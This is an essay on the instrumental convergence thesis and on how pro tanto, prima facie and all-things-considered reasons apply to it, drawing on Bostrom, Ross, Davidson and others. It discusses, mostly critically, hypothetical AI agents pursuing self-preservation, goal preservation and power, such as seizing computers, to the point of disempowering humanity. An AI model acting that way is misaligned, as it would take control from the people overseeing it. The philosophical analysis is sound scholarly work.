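# Pro tanto, prima facie and all-things-considered reasons in the instrumental convergence thesis

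## The instrumental convergence thesis and the idea of an instrumental reason

The instrumental convergence thesis is the claim that a few means, such as staying in existence or holding more resources, would help agents with many different goals. They would help an agent that wants to prove theorems as well as one that wants to make paperclips, so the thesis can be applied to agents whose goals are unknown. The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro put forward an early version in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the thesis its name and its usual wording in 2012. It has since become a premise in arguments that advanced artificial intelligence could endanger humanity. If power is among the shared means, a system might seek power over people whatever its final goal.

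The instrumental convergence argument moves from what agents have reason to do to what they will do. Even if almost any agent has a reason to acquire power, it doesn't follow that almost any agent will try to, since people often don't act on the reasons they have. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, remarks that a billion dollars would help with many ends, but that someone who values the money less than the time needed to get it will not set out to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Philosophers distinguish a prima facie reason, which merely appears to be a reason, from a pro tanto reason, which is genuine but can be outweighed, and both from an all-things-considered reason, which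 is the verdict once every reason counts. How much the thesis can predict depends on which of these kinds of reason it establishes for an agent with unknown goals.

### Bostrom's statement and the list of means

A final goal is something an agent values for its own sake, and an instrumental value is something worth having for what it leads to. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for many final goals and in many situations. Bostrom claims that several such values exist, "implying that these instrumental values are likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents".

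Thorstad splits the statement at the word "implying" into two claims. The first, Goal Realization, is that having certain things would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals. The second, Goal Pursuit, is that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to actually pursue those things. Gallow makes a similar split, but Gallow's second claim is that pursuing those things is likely to be instrumentally rational on balance for an agent with unknown goals. Gallow calls this the instrumental convergence thesis proper, though "the rational pursuit claim" is a more convenient name. One of these three claims can be true while another is false, since a thing may be useful to have but not worth pursuing, and an agent may not do what it would be rational to do.

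Bostrom lists five convergent means, of which self-preservation is the most familiar. An agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist, so it has an instrumental reason to survive even if it does not value survival for its own sake. The case for goal preservation is similar, because an agent that keeps its present goal is more likely to go on working towards it. For software agents, Bostrom thinks goal preservation is more fundamental than survival, since they can copy themselves or change hardware without any loss to the goal. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), however, argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals.

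The other three are cognitive enhancement, which improves an agent's decisions; better technology, which turns given inputs into valued outputs more efficiently; and resources. Bostrom argues that with mature technology, matter and energy could serve almost any goal, and that a modest goal need not limit how much an agent acquires. An agent whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring equipment to recheck that it had made 32 good ones, as long as no other action would serve its goal better.

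Bostrom qualifies every item on his list. An agent might alter its own goals so that a bargaining partner will trust it. One with reliable expert advisers may have little use for more intelligence of its own. Technology takes time and effort to develop and to learn. An agent that arrives late may find that competitors have already taken the resources. Most of these qualifications concern the agent's circumstances or what it takes to obtain a means, and they are compatible with the idea that the means would be useful to an agent that already had it.

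Power is not on the list, and Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, observes that the concept has little explicit role in Omohundro's or Bostrom's early papers. Later writers, among them the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the AI researcher Alexander Turner with colleagues, introduced it. This is a natural extension because, as Tarsney points out, an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything, and resources and information are ways of having more power. But whether every agent would benefit from power depends on how it is defined. If power means an ability to pursue one's ends effectively that has no downsides, then every agent would benefit from it by definition. Gallow replies that an ability to dance the Macarena that has no downsides is valuable in the same sense, and that nobody should infer from this that superintelligent machines will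 dance. Other theorists define power as having more options. On that definition the claim is substantive but open to doubt, because having more options requires more deliberation and may provoke rivals.

### Why the goals are arbitrary

Bostrom pairs the convergence thesis with the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and an agent could use that skill to count grains of sand or to cure disease.

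The goals in the argument are "arbitrary" in the sense that an agent's intelligence gives an observer no grounds for expecting one goal rather than another. Bostrom describes three ways to predict how a superintelligent agent would behave: from the goals that competent designers intended it to have, from the human motives it would inherit if it were copied from a human brain, and from the instrumental reasons it would have under almost any goal. Only the third, the appeal to convergent reasons, helps someone who knows nothing about the agent's goals.

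Gallow makes "almost any goal" precise by treating the agent's desires as a random draw from all possible desires, and Tarsney does much the same. This goes beyond the orthogonality thesis, which concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom notes that orthogonality does not imply that engineers could easily give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, report a related objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that human intentions, training materials and technical limits will constrain the goals of real systems, so the question is whether power would serve those goals. Gallow grants that training a system for a task may well make it more likely to want to do that task, but sets the worry aside for the sake of argument. A theorem about randomly drawn goals is therefore evidence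 about an actual system only to the extent that that system's goals resemble a random draw.

### Reasons that favor and reasons that explain

A normative reason is a consideration that counts in favor of an act. Most philosophers take normative reasons to be facts, which can favor an act whether or not the agent has noticed them. But people who ask for somebody's reason often want to know that person's motivating reason, the one for which they acted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor, Britain's finance minister, who taxes sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity is a normative reason to introduce it. If she is corrupt and introduces it to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company, the benefit to the company is her motivating reason, but it is not a normative reason for her, as Chancellor, to impose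 the tax.

Ignorance can also make motivating and normative reasons differ. Parfit (1997), in *Reasons and motivation*, imagines someone jumping into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief supplies a motivating reason, but there is no normative reason to jump. If the canal is frozen and the jumper has not noticed, there is a normative reason against jumping that does not influence the decision.

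Some reasons explain an act without favoring it and without being what the agent acted on. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* illustrates this with Othello, who kills Desdemona for an infidelity that never took place. The fact that he believes she was unfaithful explains the killing, but it is not what he acts on, because he sees himself as responding to what she did, not to his own belief.

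The convergence thesis involves both reasons that favor an action and reasons that explain it. Goal Realization concerns what would serve an agent's goals, whether or not the agent knows it. Goal Pursuit predicts what agents will pursue, and a fact that an agent has overlooked will not motivate it. Bostrom connects the two by claiming that the more intelligent an agent is, the more likely it is to recognize its true instrumental reasons and so to act in ways that achieve its goals. Bostrom therefore concentrates on superintelligent agents, whose instrumental reasoning would far exceed any human's.

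### Instrumental reasons

*Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, by Sharadin, states the standard view of instrumental reasons: an agent has an instrumental reason to do something if and only if, and because, doing it promotes one of the agent's goals. For example, someone who is out in the rain and wants to stay dry has an instrumental reason to put up an umbrella. They would not have this reason if the umbrella were full of holes, because putting it up would not help them stay dry, or if they wanted to get wet instead.

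Agents with different goals can share an instrumental reason, even though instrumental reasons depend on goals. Sharadin illustrates this with a magic button that immediately achieves one of the goals of whoever presses it. Every agent would have a reason to press it. Energy is a more realistic candidate, because an agent can use it directly or trade it for whatever its goal requires. Moral philosophers used this form of argument long before anyone applied it to machines. John Rawls's "primary goods" are things that rational and reasonable people would want whatever their idea of a good life. On one common reading, Kant argues that limited beings will sometimes need help whatever their goals are, and so have reason to want a world where people help one another. While these arguments support cooperation, Bostrom uses the same form of argument to conclude that agents would have a reason to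 take resources people depend on.

The natural way to define "promoting" a goal is as making its achievement more probable, but this definition is incomplete unless it specifies a baseline for comparison. Sharadin's main objection to Bostrom starts from the question of what that baseline should be.

Philosophers also disagree about whether having a goal is enough to give an agent a reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) describes a madman who wants a nuclear war more than anything and knows that pressing a button would start one. He ought to press it if reasons are based on desires, but presumably not if they are based on what is worth achieving. Bostrom takes no side, and partly for that reason he makes the thesis one about intelligence, since an agent can be very good at finding means to a worthless end.

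Even when someone has an instrumental reason to do something, it may not be what they ought to do. The same encyclopedia entry describes someone who ought to take a job in Alaska. Flying would get them there, which is arguably some reason to fly. But the ticket costs more than the job will pay, and they could travel free on a merchant ship, so flying is not what they ought to do.

### Expected utility

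Decision theorists compare means that differ in their drawbacks and chance of working by their expected utility, which is the average value of an act's possible outcomes, judged by the agent's own goals and weighted by probability. The formula is EU(A) = Σ P(o given A) × U(o), where the sum runs over every possible outcome o of act A, P is the outcome's probability if the agent does A, and U is its utility, a number for how strongly the agent prefers it. Utility need not reflect pleasure or self-interest. For example, someone who would rather give money to charity than spend it on dinners assigns the gift a higher utility.

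The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry with free hands has a utility of 10, staying dry but carrying the umbrella has a utility of 5, and getting wet has a utility of 0.

| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 | 5 |
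| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4 |

Taking the umbrella is the better choice. Now suppose the walker minds the rain less, so that being burdened has a utility of 4, getting wet 2 and having free hands 8. The order of preference is the same, but taking the umbrella now scores 4 and leaving it scores (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, so the walker should leave it at home. In both versions there is an instrumental reason to take the umbrella, because taking it guarantees a dry walk and leaving it gives only a 40 percent chance of one. That reason is strong enough to decide the choice only in the first version. An observer who knew that the walker preferred being dry to being wet, but not by how much, could not tell which choice was rational.

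Modeling agents as expected utility maximizers suits an argument about arbitrary goals because the model constrains how an agent pursues its goals but, as Tarsney notes, is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. Tarsney nonetheless calls the model a substantive assumption, and is skeptical of the argument that any sufficiently optimized agent must fit it.

### Four questions for the inference

Suppose an agent's only goal is to calculate digits of pi, and it has an opportunity to seize a large number of computers. There is a reason for it to seize them if doing so would promote the calculation. Goal Realization is relevant to whether there is such a reason but does not quite settle it, because it concerns the benefit of having the computers and not the act of taking them.

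Sharadin remarks that the literature tends to address only whether convergent reasons exist, not how strong they are, and suspects that they are usually very weak.

The reason to seize computers may be outweighed, since seizing them takes time away from calculating and the attempt might fail. Gallow argues that calling these drawbacks trivial for a superintelligence assumes something about its desires, because a drawback is something an agent does not want, and orthogonality was supposed to leave those desires open. The rational pursuit claim is that the balance of reasons is still likely to favor pursuit for an agent with unknown goals.

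An agent may fail to act on a reason it has, because it misses the reason or does not choose by expected utility. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would pursue the convergent means. Thorstad adds that the argument for catastrophe also depends on how far they would go. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they are likely to pursue such things to a degree that, if successful, would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad observes that most people pursue some money, but few would rob a bank for it and hardly anyone seeks control of the world.

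## Prima facie, pro tanto and all-things-considered reasons

Moral philosophers developed the vocabulary for reasons that can be outweighed partly to explain how it can be right to break a promise. In *The Right and the Good*, the Scottish philosopher W. D. Ross (1930) imagines having promised to meet a friend for some trivial purpose, then finding that he could prevent a serious accident or help its victims by breaking the promise. Ross thinks breaking it would plainly be right. On Ross's reading, Kant could not agree, because he allowed no exceptions to the duty to keep promises, even to relieve distress. G. E. Moore could agree, but only because helping would produce more good, which Moore thought was the only thing that makes acts right. Ross finds both theories too simple. He holds that there is a duty to keep the promise and a duty to relieve distress, and that in these circumstances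 the second is "more of a duty".

Ross calls each of these a prima facie duty. An act has this status because it is of a certain kind, such as keeping a promise, and would be a "duty proper" if it were not also of some other morally significant kind. A duty proper is what the person actually ought to do, and whether an act is one depends on all the morally significant kinds it belongs to. Going to meet the friend is a prima facie duty because it keeps a promise, but it is not the duty proper because it also leaves accident victims without help.

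Ross compares this with physics. Gravity gives a body a tendency to move in one direction, but its actual movement depends on all the forces on it. The comparison is imperfect, because being untrue does not cause a lie to be wrong. Ross thinks the relation is more like the one between the attributes of a geometrical figure. He also thinks the general principles of prima facie duty are as self-evident as the axioms of arithmetic, but that nobody can deduce from them what to do when they conflict. A judgment about duty proper is only a more or less probable opinion, like a critic's judgment of how beautiful a poem is, which cannot be deduced from a list of the poem's beauties and defects.

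Ross apologizes for the phrase "prima facie duty" because a prima facie duty is not strictly a kind of duty, only something related to duty. The Latin, which means "at first sight", also suggests an appearance that may turn out to be an illusion, whereas Ross means "an objective fact involved in the nature of the situation". He considers the word "claim", which his colleague H. A. Prichard suggested, since a friend to whom one has made a promise has a claim on one. But that word describes the matter from the friend's side, and it does not fit the duty to improve one's own character, because a character cannot literally make claims on its owner. Ross keeps "prima facie" because he has no better term.

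### Kagan's correction

Shelly Kagan proposed the better term "pro tanto" ("to that extent") in *The Limits of Morality* (1989) for a genuine reason that can be outweighed. Kagan reserves "prima facie" for what the Latin suggests, a consideration that appears to be a reason but may not be one. Dabbagh (2018) notes in *The Problem of Explanation and Reason-Giving Account of pro tanto Duties* that Brad Hooker prefers "pro tanto" on the same grounds. Ross's "prima facie duties" are therefore pro tanto duties in the modern sense, and readers need to make that substitution when reading Ross or later writers who kept his wording.

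A prima facie reason, in Kagan's sense, is something that appears to be a reason, though further inquiry may show that it is not one. A pro tanto reason has some weight, but other reasons may outweigh it. An all-things-considered verdict is a judgment about what the agent has most reason to do, given every relevant reason.

The same consideration can be both a prima facie and a pro tanto reason, since many things that look like reasons are reasons. A pro tanto reason can exist without appearing to anyone, as with the unnoticed ice in Parfit's canal example. The classification may be incomplete. In *Particularism and Presumptive Reasons*, Cullity argues for a further kind, the "presumptive reason", which is neither pro tanto nor prima facie and need not be conclusive.

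### Duties, reasons and tendencies

Kagan's terminology also replaces "duty" with "reason", and philosophers disagree about whether this is faithful to Ross. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) lists four readings of a prima facie duty: a tendency to be right or wrong, a responsibility, a moral reason, and simply a reason. It describes the last two as controversial, although Ross later wrote that the fact of having promised "constitutes a reason why it should be fulfilled".

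Ross himself used the word "tendency" in 1930. He meant something that holds in every case, not that keeping promises is right more often than not. Any act of keeping a promise is right insofar as it keeps the promise, just as any isosceles triangle has two equal angles whatever its area. Pietroski, in *Prima Facie Obligations*, extends the comparison with science by treating moral principles like ceteris paribus laws, which are generalizations that hold other things being equal.

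On the rival reading, prima facie duties are "recommenders not recommendations", as Stratton-Lake puts it in *Recalcitrant Pluralism*. Someone who is told that they ought to hand over £20 can ask why. If the answer is that they ought to do something else, they can ask why again. To avoid a regress, the explanation has to end in a fact that is not about what they ought to do, such as the fact that they promised. Stratton-Lake believes that any fact that explains why someone ought to do something also gives them a reason to do it, but admits not knowing how to argue for this.

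An objection to this reading is that reasons are much more common than duties. Dabbagh, who defends the reading, concedes that a person with a headache has a good reason but no duty to take a painkiller, and that someone who has already given a great deal to Oxfam has a reason but no duty to give more. Dabbagh therefore counts only moral reasons that "insist" on an act. Darwall (2017) defines a moral reason as a fact that tends to make an act obligatory, which brings the two readings together. *More Right than Wrong* criticises Ross more harshly, arguing that he never makes sense of how a prima facie duty relates to duty proper, and that it would be better to drop duty proper and ask only what we have most duty to do.

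This dispute has little effect on instrumental reasons, because they need not involve any duty. But Ross's idea that a consideration can count in favor of an act and yet be outweighed still applies to them.

### Outweighing and undercutting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weighing Reasons* gives an example of outweighing that is close to Ross's. Someone who has promised to meet a friend at a café sees a child in a burning building on the way there. If the only drawback of saving the child is breaking the promise, they are required to save the child, because the reason to do so is stronger. The promise is still a reason to meet the friend, and it would have outweighed a weaker reason, such as wanting to stay in and rest.

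Now suppose that there is no fire, but the friend obtained the promise by threats. Many people would say that such a promise gives no reason to go to the café. The threats prevent the promise from being a reason, and they can do this without being a reason to stay away. This is undercutting, and the encyclopedia entry calls a fact that does it a "disabler". The idea is familiar in the theory of knowledge. A wall's looking red is normally a reason to believe that it is red, but not for someone who knows that a red lamp is shining on it. The lamp removes the support that the wall's appearance would have given, without showing that the wall is some other color.

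Ross later accepted something similar about promises. In *Foundations of Ethics* (1939), he allowed that certain conditions cancel the duty to keep a promise, and Dabbagh takes this to mean that the promise then has no weight. This fits awkwardly with the comparison to triangles, unless the feature that always counts is keeping a promise that nothing has cancelled.

Instrumental reasons can also be outweighed or undercut. The nuisance of carrying an umbrella may outweigh the reason to take it, whereas a canopy full of holes undercuts that reason. Undercutting also explains many merely apparent reasons. A person who does not know about the holes mistakenly thinks there is a reason to take the umbrella.

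Some facts weaken a reason without removing it. The encyclopedia entry compares these facts to a dimmer and disablers to an off switch. For example, the reason to help someone in trouble may be weaker if the trouble is their own fault.

### What remains after defeat

To find out whether a consideration was outweighed or was never a reason in that situation, we can imagine the situation without the opposing reasons and with everything else unchanged. Without the fire, the person on the way to the café ought to keep going. If the friend had used threats, however, there would be no reason to go even if there were no reason to stay at home. This test is close to Ross's definition of a prima facie duty as something that would be a duty proper if nothing else of moral significance were involved.

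Another way is to check whether compunction or a duty to make amends remains after a consideration is defeated. Ross observes that people who rightly break a promise to relieve distress feel "not indeed shame or repentance, but certainly compunction", and recognize a duty to make it up to the other person somehow. He takes this as a sign that they still acknowledge the duty to keep the promise. By contrast, someone who breaks a promise made under threat owes no compensation.

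Neither sign is fully reliable. People feel guilty about things they had no reason to do, and some feel nothing when they let down a friend. Compensation has to be owed to someone, and with most instrumental reasons it is owed to no one. A traveler who passes up a cheap flight because the connection is too risky had a real reason to book it, but has nobody to compensate.

A more general sign that an outweighed reason persists is that it still affects the choice among the remaining options. Suppose there are two equally good ways to save the child, and one of them leaves time to telephone the café. The promise still favors that one, which would be hard to explain if the fire had cancelled the promise. Further evidence is how strong an opposing reason must be to outweigh a promise. Ross imagines that keeping a promise to one person would produce 1,000 units of good, while another act would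 produce 1,001 units for someone else. If promises had no weight of their own, the extra unit would be enough to justify breaking the promise. Ross thinks it would take a much larger difference to justify that.

These signs cannot show whether an apparent reason is real before something has opposed it. A prima facie reason can be tested by learning more of the facts and seeing whether it still looks like a reason. If it does not, it has no weight in later choices, though the person may still regret the mistake. An all-things-considered verdict can be tested by looking for a relevant reason that has been left out. If adding one would change the answer, the original answer was only a mistaken opinion about the verdict, whereas a pro tanto reason is still a reason when it is outweighed.

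### Davidson and the step to a conclusion

The American philosopher Donald Davidson gave "prima facie" another meaning in "How is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970), reprinted in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). Davidson starts by asking how true principles can conflict. Someone might think that they ought to speak because it will save a life, and ought not to because it will be a lie. If each principle implies what they ought to do, the two together imply a contradiction.

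Davidson thinks that attaching "prima facie" to the conclusions does not help much. The person can then consistently say that speaking is prima facie better than staying silent and that staying silent is prima facie better than speaking. But this means only that there is something to be said for each, which is probably true of any action, and it does not settle what they should do.

Davidson's solution comes from Carl Hempel's work on reasoning from evidence. Consider two arguments about the weather:

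- If the barometer falls, it almost certainly will rain. The barometer is falling. So it almost certainly will rain.
- If the sky is red at night, it almost certainly won't rain. The sky is red tonight. So it almost certainly won't rain.

Someone could have equally good grounds for the premises of both arguments, but the conclusions are incompatible. "Almost certainly" describes how strongly the evidence supports the conclusion, and the mistake is to treat it as part of the conclusion. Conditional probabilities avoid this problem. The probability of rain could be 0.8 given a falling barometer, and 0.3 given a falling barometer and a red sky. These figures are consistent, but a forecaster who knows about the red sky cannot rely on the first one alone.

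Davidson treats practical judgments in the same way. He writes pf(*a* is better than *b*, *r*) to mean that *r* makes *a* better than *b* so far as *r* goes. "Prima facie" describes the relation between a judgment and its grounds, not a kind of goodness or duty, and it does not mean that the grounds are merely apparent. The principle that lying is wrong becomes pf(*x* is wrong, *x* is a lie), which means that an act's being a lie counts towards its being wrong.

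On this account, nobody can detach the conclusion from its grounds and assert it by itself. The following argument is therefore invalid:

1. In so far as it keeps a promise, going to the café is better than stopping at the fire.
2. Going to the café would keep a promise.
3. Therefore, going to the café is better than stopping at the fire.

In the example of the burning building, both premises are true but the conclusion is false. The same form of argument also yields the opposite conclusion, so it cannot establish either one: in so far as it saves a child, stopping is better than going to the café; stopping would save a child; therefore stopping is better. The fallacy is to treat what one reason supports as what all the reasons support. It does not depend on mistaking an apparent reason for a real one, since the promise is a genuine reason throughout.

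Adding further premises of the same kind does not repair the argument. Davidson points out that there is no general formula for working out how strongly a set of considerations supports a conclusion from how strongly each one supports it separately. Ross had already denied that anyone could deduce a verdict from the principles of duty. Davidson adds that even a judgment that takes account of every consideration known to the agent is still conditional, because it states what those considerations support. To act, the agent must also judge outright that *a* is better than *b*. Davidson holds that a rational person bases this outright judgment on all the available relevant reasons, though weak-willed people do not.

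*Prima facie and seeming duties* retains detachment. It formalizes Ross's principles as universal conditionals, the form that Davidson rejects, and shows how to detach a "seeming duty" from them. But a conclusion about what seems to be someone's duty is weaker than one about what their duty is, so this does not justify the step from "better in one respect" to "better".

### All the facts or all that someone has considered

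"All things considered" can refer to all the facts or only to the facts that someone has taken into account. Davidson uses the second meaning. He accepts that if *a* is better than *b* in the light of all truths, then *a* simply is better than *b*, so detaching that conclusion is valid. But when a person says that something is best all things considered, the "things" are what that person knows, believes or values. The judgment can be reasonable and still be wrong because of a fact the person could not have known.

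The two meanings can lead to different conclusions about whether the walker should have taken an umbrella. Taking it had the higher expected utility, so the walker did well to take it. But if the day stayed dry, leaving it at home would have been better in light of all the facts.

Ross thinks that whether an act is right depends on the facts. He considers the suggestion that the right act is the one a person should think is their duty, given the available evidence, and replies that someone who later learned all the facts would say that a different act had been right. They might add that they were not to blame, but Ross thinks this changes the subject from whether the act was right to whether it was morally good.

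The second meaning also has a more demanding version. Henden (2006), in *The role of all things considered judgements in practical deliberation*, discusses someone who has weighed every reason they have but thinks they should find out more before deciding. It would be odd for that person to say what is best all things considered. Paul Grice and Judith Baker therefore require that the agent has also done whatever inquiry the occasion called for. They argue against Davidson that anyone who believes they have met this standard must, to be consistent, accept the conclusion outright. Henden accepts the standard but argues that the resulting judgment is still conditional and open to defeat.

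Even a judgment that meets Grice and Baker's standard can leave out a fact that no reasonable inquiry would have revealed. An agent with misleading evidence may therefore choose rationally and still set back its own goal.

### Narrow margins and decisive reasons

A verdict does not show how much the reasons on one side outweigh those on the other. As an illustration, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the reason to save the child 100 units of weight and the reason to keep the promise 25. If the reason to keep the promise had 99 units, the verdict would be the same, but a slight change in circumstances could reverse it, as in the umbrella example.

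John McDowell's account of virtue would remove this difference in some cases. McDowell holds that when virtue requires someone not to eat a third donut, the pleasure of eating it gives them no reason to do so. The requirement "silences" the pleasure, which appears to be a form of undercutting. The encyclopedia entry objects that this is odd when the reasons are closely balanced. Suppose the reasons to refuse the donut only just outweigh the reasons to eat it. Virtue would then require refusing it, and that requirement would eliminate the reasons to eat it, so a close balance of reasons would become entirely one-sided. If that is implausible, the outweighed reasons must still be reasons after the verdict, as they are on Ross's view.

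The phrase "decisive reason" is ambiguous too. Saying that someone has decisive reason to do something may mean that the reasons taken together favor doing it. But "a decisive reason" may be the particular consideration that settles the matter. A. C. Ewing spoke of a "conclusive" reason, as opposed to a merely good one, when someone has an all-things-considered duty. Broome (2004), in *Reasons*, distinguishes a pro tanto reason from a "perfect reason", a fact that explains why someone ought to do something.

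Reasons can be decisive together even when none of them is decisive alone. For someone deciding whether to walk to work in light rain, neither saving the bus fare nor getting some exercise might be enough to make walking the better choice, but the two together might be. Reasons do not always combine by addition, however. A reason can also be decisive in one choice and not in another. The promise to meet at the café is decisive in the choice between going out and staying in to rest, but not in the choice of whether to walk past the fire.

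## How reasons are weighed against each other

Ross and Davidson both denied that there is a general formula for getting from separate considerations to a verdict. Philosophers still talk about "weighing" reasons, though, and several have built models of what this involves. Cullity calls one familiar model the "Simple Picture". In this model, each reason for or against an act has a weight, the weights can be added up, and people ought to do whatever they have most reason to do. Ruth Chang, Joshua Gert, John Horty and Joseph Raz have each proposed a different departure from this picture, and all four have essays in Errol Lord and Barry Maguire's collection *Weighing Reasons* (2016).

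In these models, weighing is how reasons determine what someone ought to do, which may be quite different from how the person decides. Tucker (2025) remarks in *The Weight of Reasons* that it would be silly to write out and weigh all the reasons before every second cup of coffee. Some systems of norms do not involve weighing reasons at all. Lawmakers presumably weighed reasons when they set the American drinking age at 21, but once the law exists, all that matters is whether someone has broken it. Tucker assumes that morality and practical rationality do involve weighing reasons.

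### The balance scale

The metaphor of weighing suggests a scale with two pans. Reasons for an act go on one pan, reasons for the alternative go on the other, and the heavier side decides what to do. In the simplest version, a reason has the same weight wherever it occurs, and weights on the same pan add up. For example, a reason of weight 5 to gain resources by buying more computers would outweigh one objection of weight 3, but not two separate objections of that weight.

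In *Reason fundamentalism and what is wrong with it*, Broome defines a pro tanto reason as anything that has a weight and a direction, for or against an act, in a "weighing explanation" of what someone ought to do. If the reasons for the act have the greater combined weight, the person ought to do it. Otherwise, it is not the case that they ought to. A force in mechanics can be defined in a similar way, as anything that has a strength and a direction and combines with others to explain how a body accelerates. Broome contrasts pro tanto reasons with "pro toto" reasons, which he had earlier called perfect reasons.

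Broome thinks that the weights of reasons are vague and need not combine "in anything like an additive fashion". He does not say that they are fixed, and he does not know whether anyone will produce a cogent account of how they combine.

Kearns and Star, in *Weighing Explanations*, object that Broome's definition leaves weight itself mysterious. Everyone understands how a heavier object tips a scale, but that is only a metaphor for what a reason does. They think that if normative weight is a basic notion that nobody can explain, the definition may be no improvement on the view of Parfit and T. M. Scanlon that "reason" cannot be defined. They also point out that people usually work out what they ought to do by considering their reasons, whereas someone looking for an explanation normally starts from the fact to be explained. They propose instead that a reason to do something is evidence that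 one ought to do it.

Comparisons of weight are still meaningful despite this objection. A reason's weight is reflected in what it would take to outweigh it, and people can often judge that without a theory of what weight is. But the objection does mean that the numbers in this literature are illustrative rather than measured. Expected utility is different because its numbers come from the agent's preferences.

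### Why weights do not simply add

Reasons do not always combine by addition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone deciding whether to go for an afternoon run. Heat and rain are each a reason not to run. But rain makes the heat easier to bear, so running in both may be less unpleasant than running in either alone. If so, heat and rain together are a weaker reason to stay at home than each would be by itself.

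A common response is that heat and rain are derivative reasons, meaning they count against running only because they would make the runner miserable. The fundamental reason, whose force doesn't depend on any other reason, is how miserable the run would be. The runner should therefore estimate the misery of running in that day's weather and count it once. Adding a figure for heat to a figure for rain gives the wrong answer, and adding both to a figure for misery makes the error worse.

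Instrumental reasons are derivative because, on the standard view that Sharadin describes, they come from the agent's goals. If an agent wants to compute digits of pi, its reason to get better hardware comes entirely from the extra digits the hardware would let it compute. The reason to get hardware is genuine, but anyone who weighs it separately from the reason to get more digits counts those digits twice.

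The same mistake is easy to make with a list of convergent means. An agent that acquires a data center might gain resources, technology and power at once. If each of these matters to the agent only because of the digits it will help produce, the agent does not have three reasons whose weights add up. Separate means can also interfere with each other, as heat and rain do. Two computers might each allow 50 more digits alone but only 60 more together, because the power supply cannot run both at full speed.

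Fundamental reasons can also overlap. That shooting someone would cause pain is a reason not to do it, and so is the fact that it would cause severe pain. Neither seems to derive from the other, but the total reason is not their sum. Tucker denies that such cases count against the comparison with physical weight. The weight of a phone and its processor is not the sum of their individual weights, because the phone's weight already includes the processor's. Maguire and Snedegar (2021), in *Normative metaphysics for accountants*, also defend the balancing model against cases of overlap between distinct reasons.

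Tucker's own principle, Restricted Addition, is that reasons add if they are fundamental, do not overlap and bear on fully specified options, and if everything in the context that affects their weights stays the same. This is compatible with the examples of the run and the shooting. It also means that we can't work out how strong the case for an act is by counting the considerations in its favor.

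### How context changes a reason

The condition about context is there because Jonathan Dancy argued in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004) that the same consideration can count differently in different situations. This view is called holism, and the opposing view, that a reason has the same weight and direction everywhere, is called atomism. Holists think context can matter through disablers, such as the threats that cancel a promise, and through reversal. For example, someone's enjoyment of an activity is normally a reason to help them do it, but Dancy thinks it is a reason not to help if the activity is humiliating people. Some other holists doubt that the reason really reverses in this case.

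Context can also enable or amplify a reason. A benefit to a beaver may be a reason to act, while a benefit to a bacterium is not, because only the beaver is sentient. The beaver's sentience is then an enabler, a fact that allows another fact to be a reason. A parent who can save either their own child or two other children seems at least permitted to save their own. Holists explain this by saying that parenthood amplifies the reason to save one's own child, so that it weighs at least as much as the reason to save the other two.

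An example from Kearns and Star shows how hard it can be to tell an enabler from a reason. Jake finds someone who urgently needs medical help, lying next to an unlocked Mercedes with the keys in the ignition. Depending on what the listener already knows, a bystander could mention either her condition or the car to explain why Jake ought to drive her to the hospital. But many philosophers would say that only her condition is a reason, and that the car is merely an enabler. An unguarded data center is like the Mercedes. It gives an agent the opportunity to seize computers, but any reason to seize them has to come from what the computers would do for the agent's goal.

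Holism is compatible with the balance scale. Tucker thinks that context first determines which reasons go on the scale and how much they weigh, and that the scale then works as usual. He compares this to physical weight, which depends on both an object's mass and its location. Dancy argues that holism leads to particularism, the view that context matters so pervasively that no finite set of principles could describe its effects. Tucker and others deny that particularism follows.

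According to holists, circumstances can weaken a reason to gain resources enough that other reasons outweigh it. For example, an agent has less reason to buy computers if it has little electricity to run them.

### Excluded reasons and ranked rules

Raz, a legal philosopher, argued that some reasons, which he called exclusionary reasons, bar a person from acting on other reasons. In the encyclopedia's example, you promise your partner that when you spend your next bonus, you will consider only what is best for your daughter and not your enjoyment of coffee. When the bonus arrives, you notice an expensive espresso machine that you would love to own.

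The promise is a reason not to buy the machine *for the sake of your enjoyment*. It is not a reason against buying the machine, since you could buy it without breaking your word if it were best for your daughter. Your enjoyment is still a reason to buy the machine, which it would not be if the promise were a disabler, and it is no less weighty than before. If your daughter is already so happy that the money will make little difference to her, the promise may require you to spend it on her even though the other reasons, on balance, strongly favor the machine.

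Raz regarded this result as an attraction of the theory, but several critics, including Chang, regard it as a defect. Daniel Whiting instead objects that an exclusionary reason would be a reason for something nobody can do. He argues that people can refrain from an act for a reason, but cannot, for a reason, refrain from acting for a particular reason. Sophie Keeling replies that people have the same sort of control over which reasons they act on as over their beliefs, which we do assess as rational or irrational.

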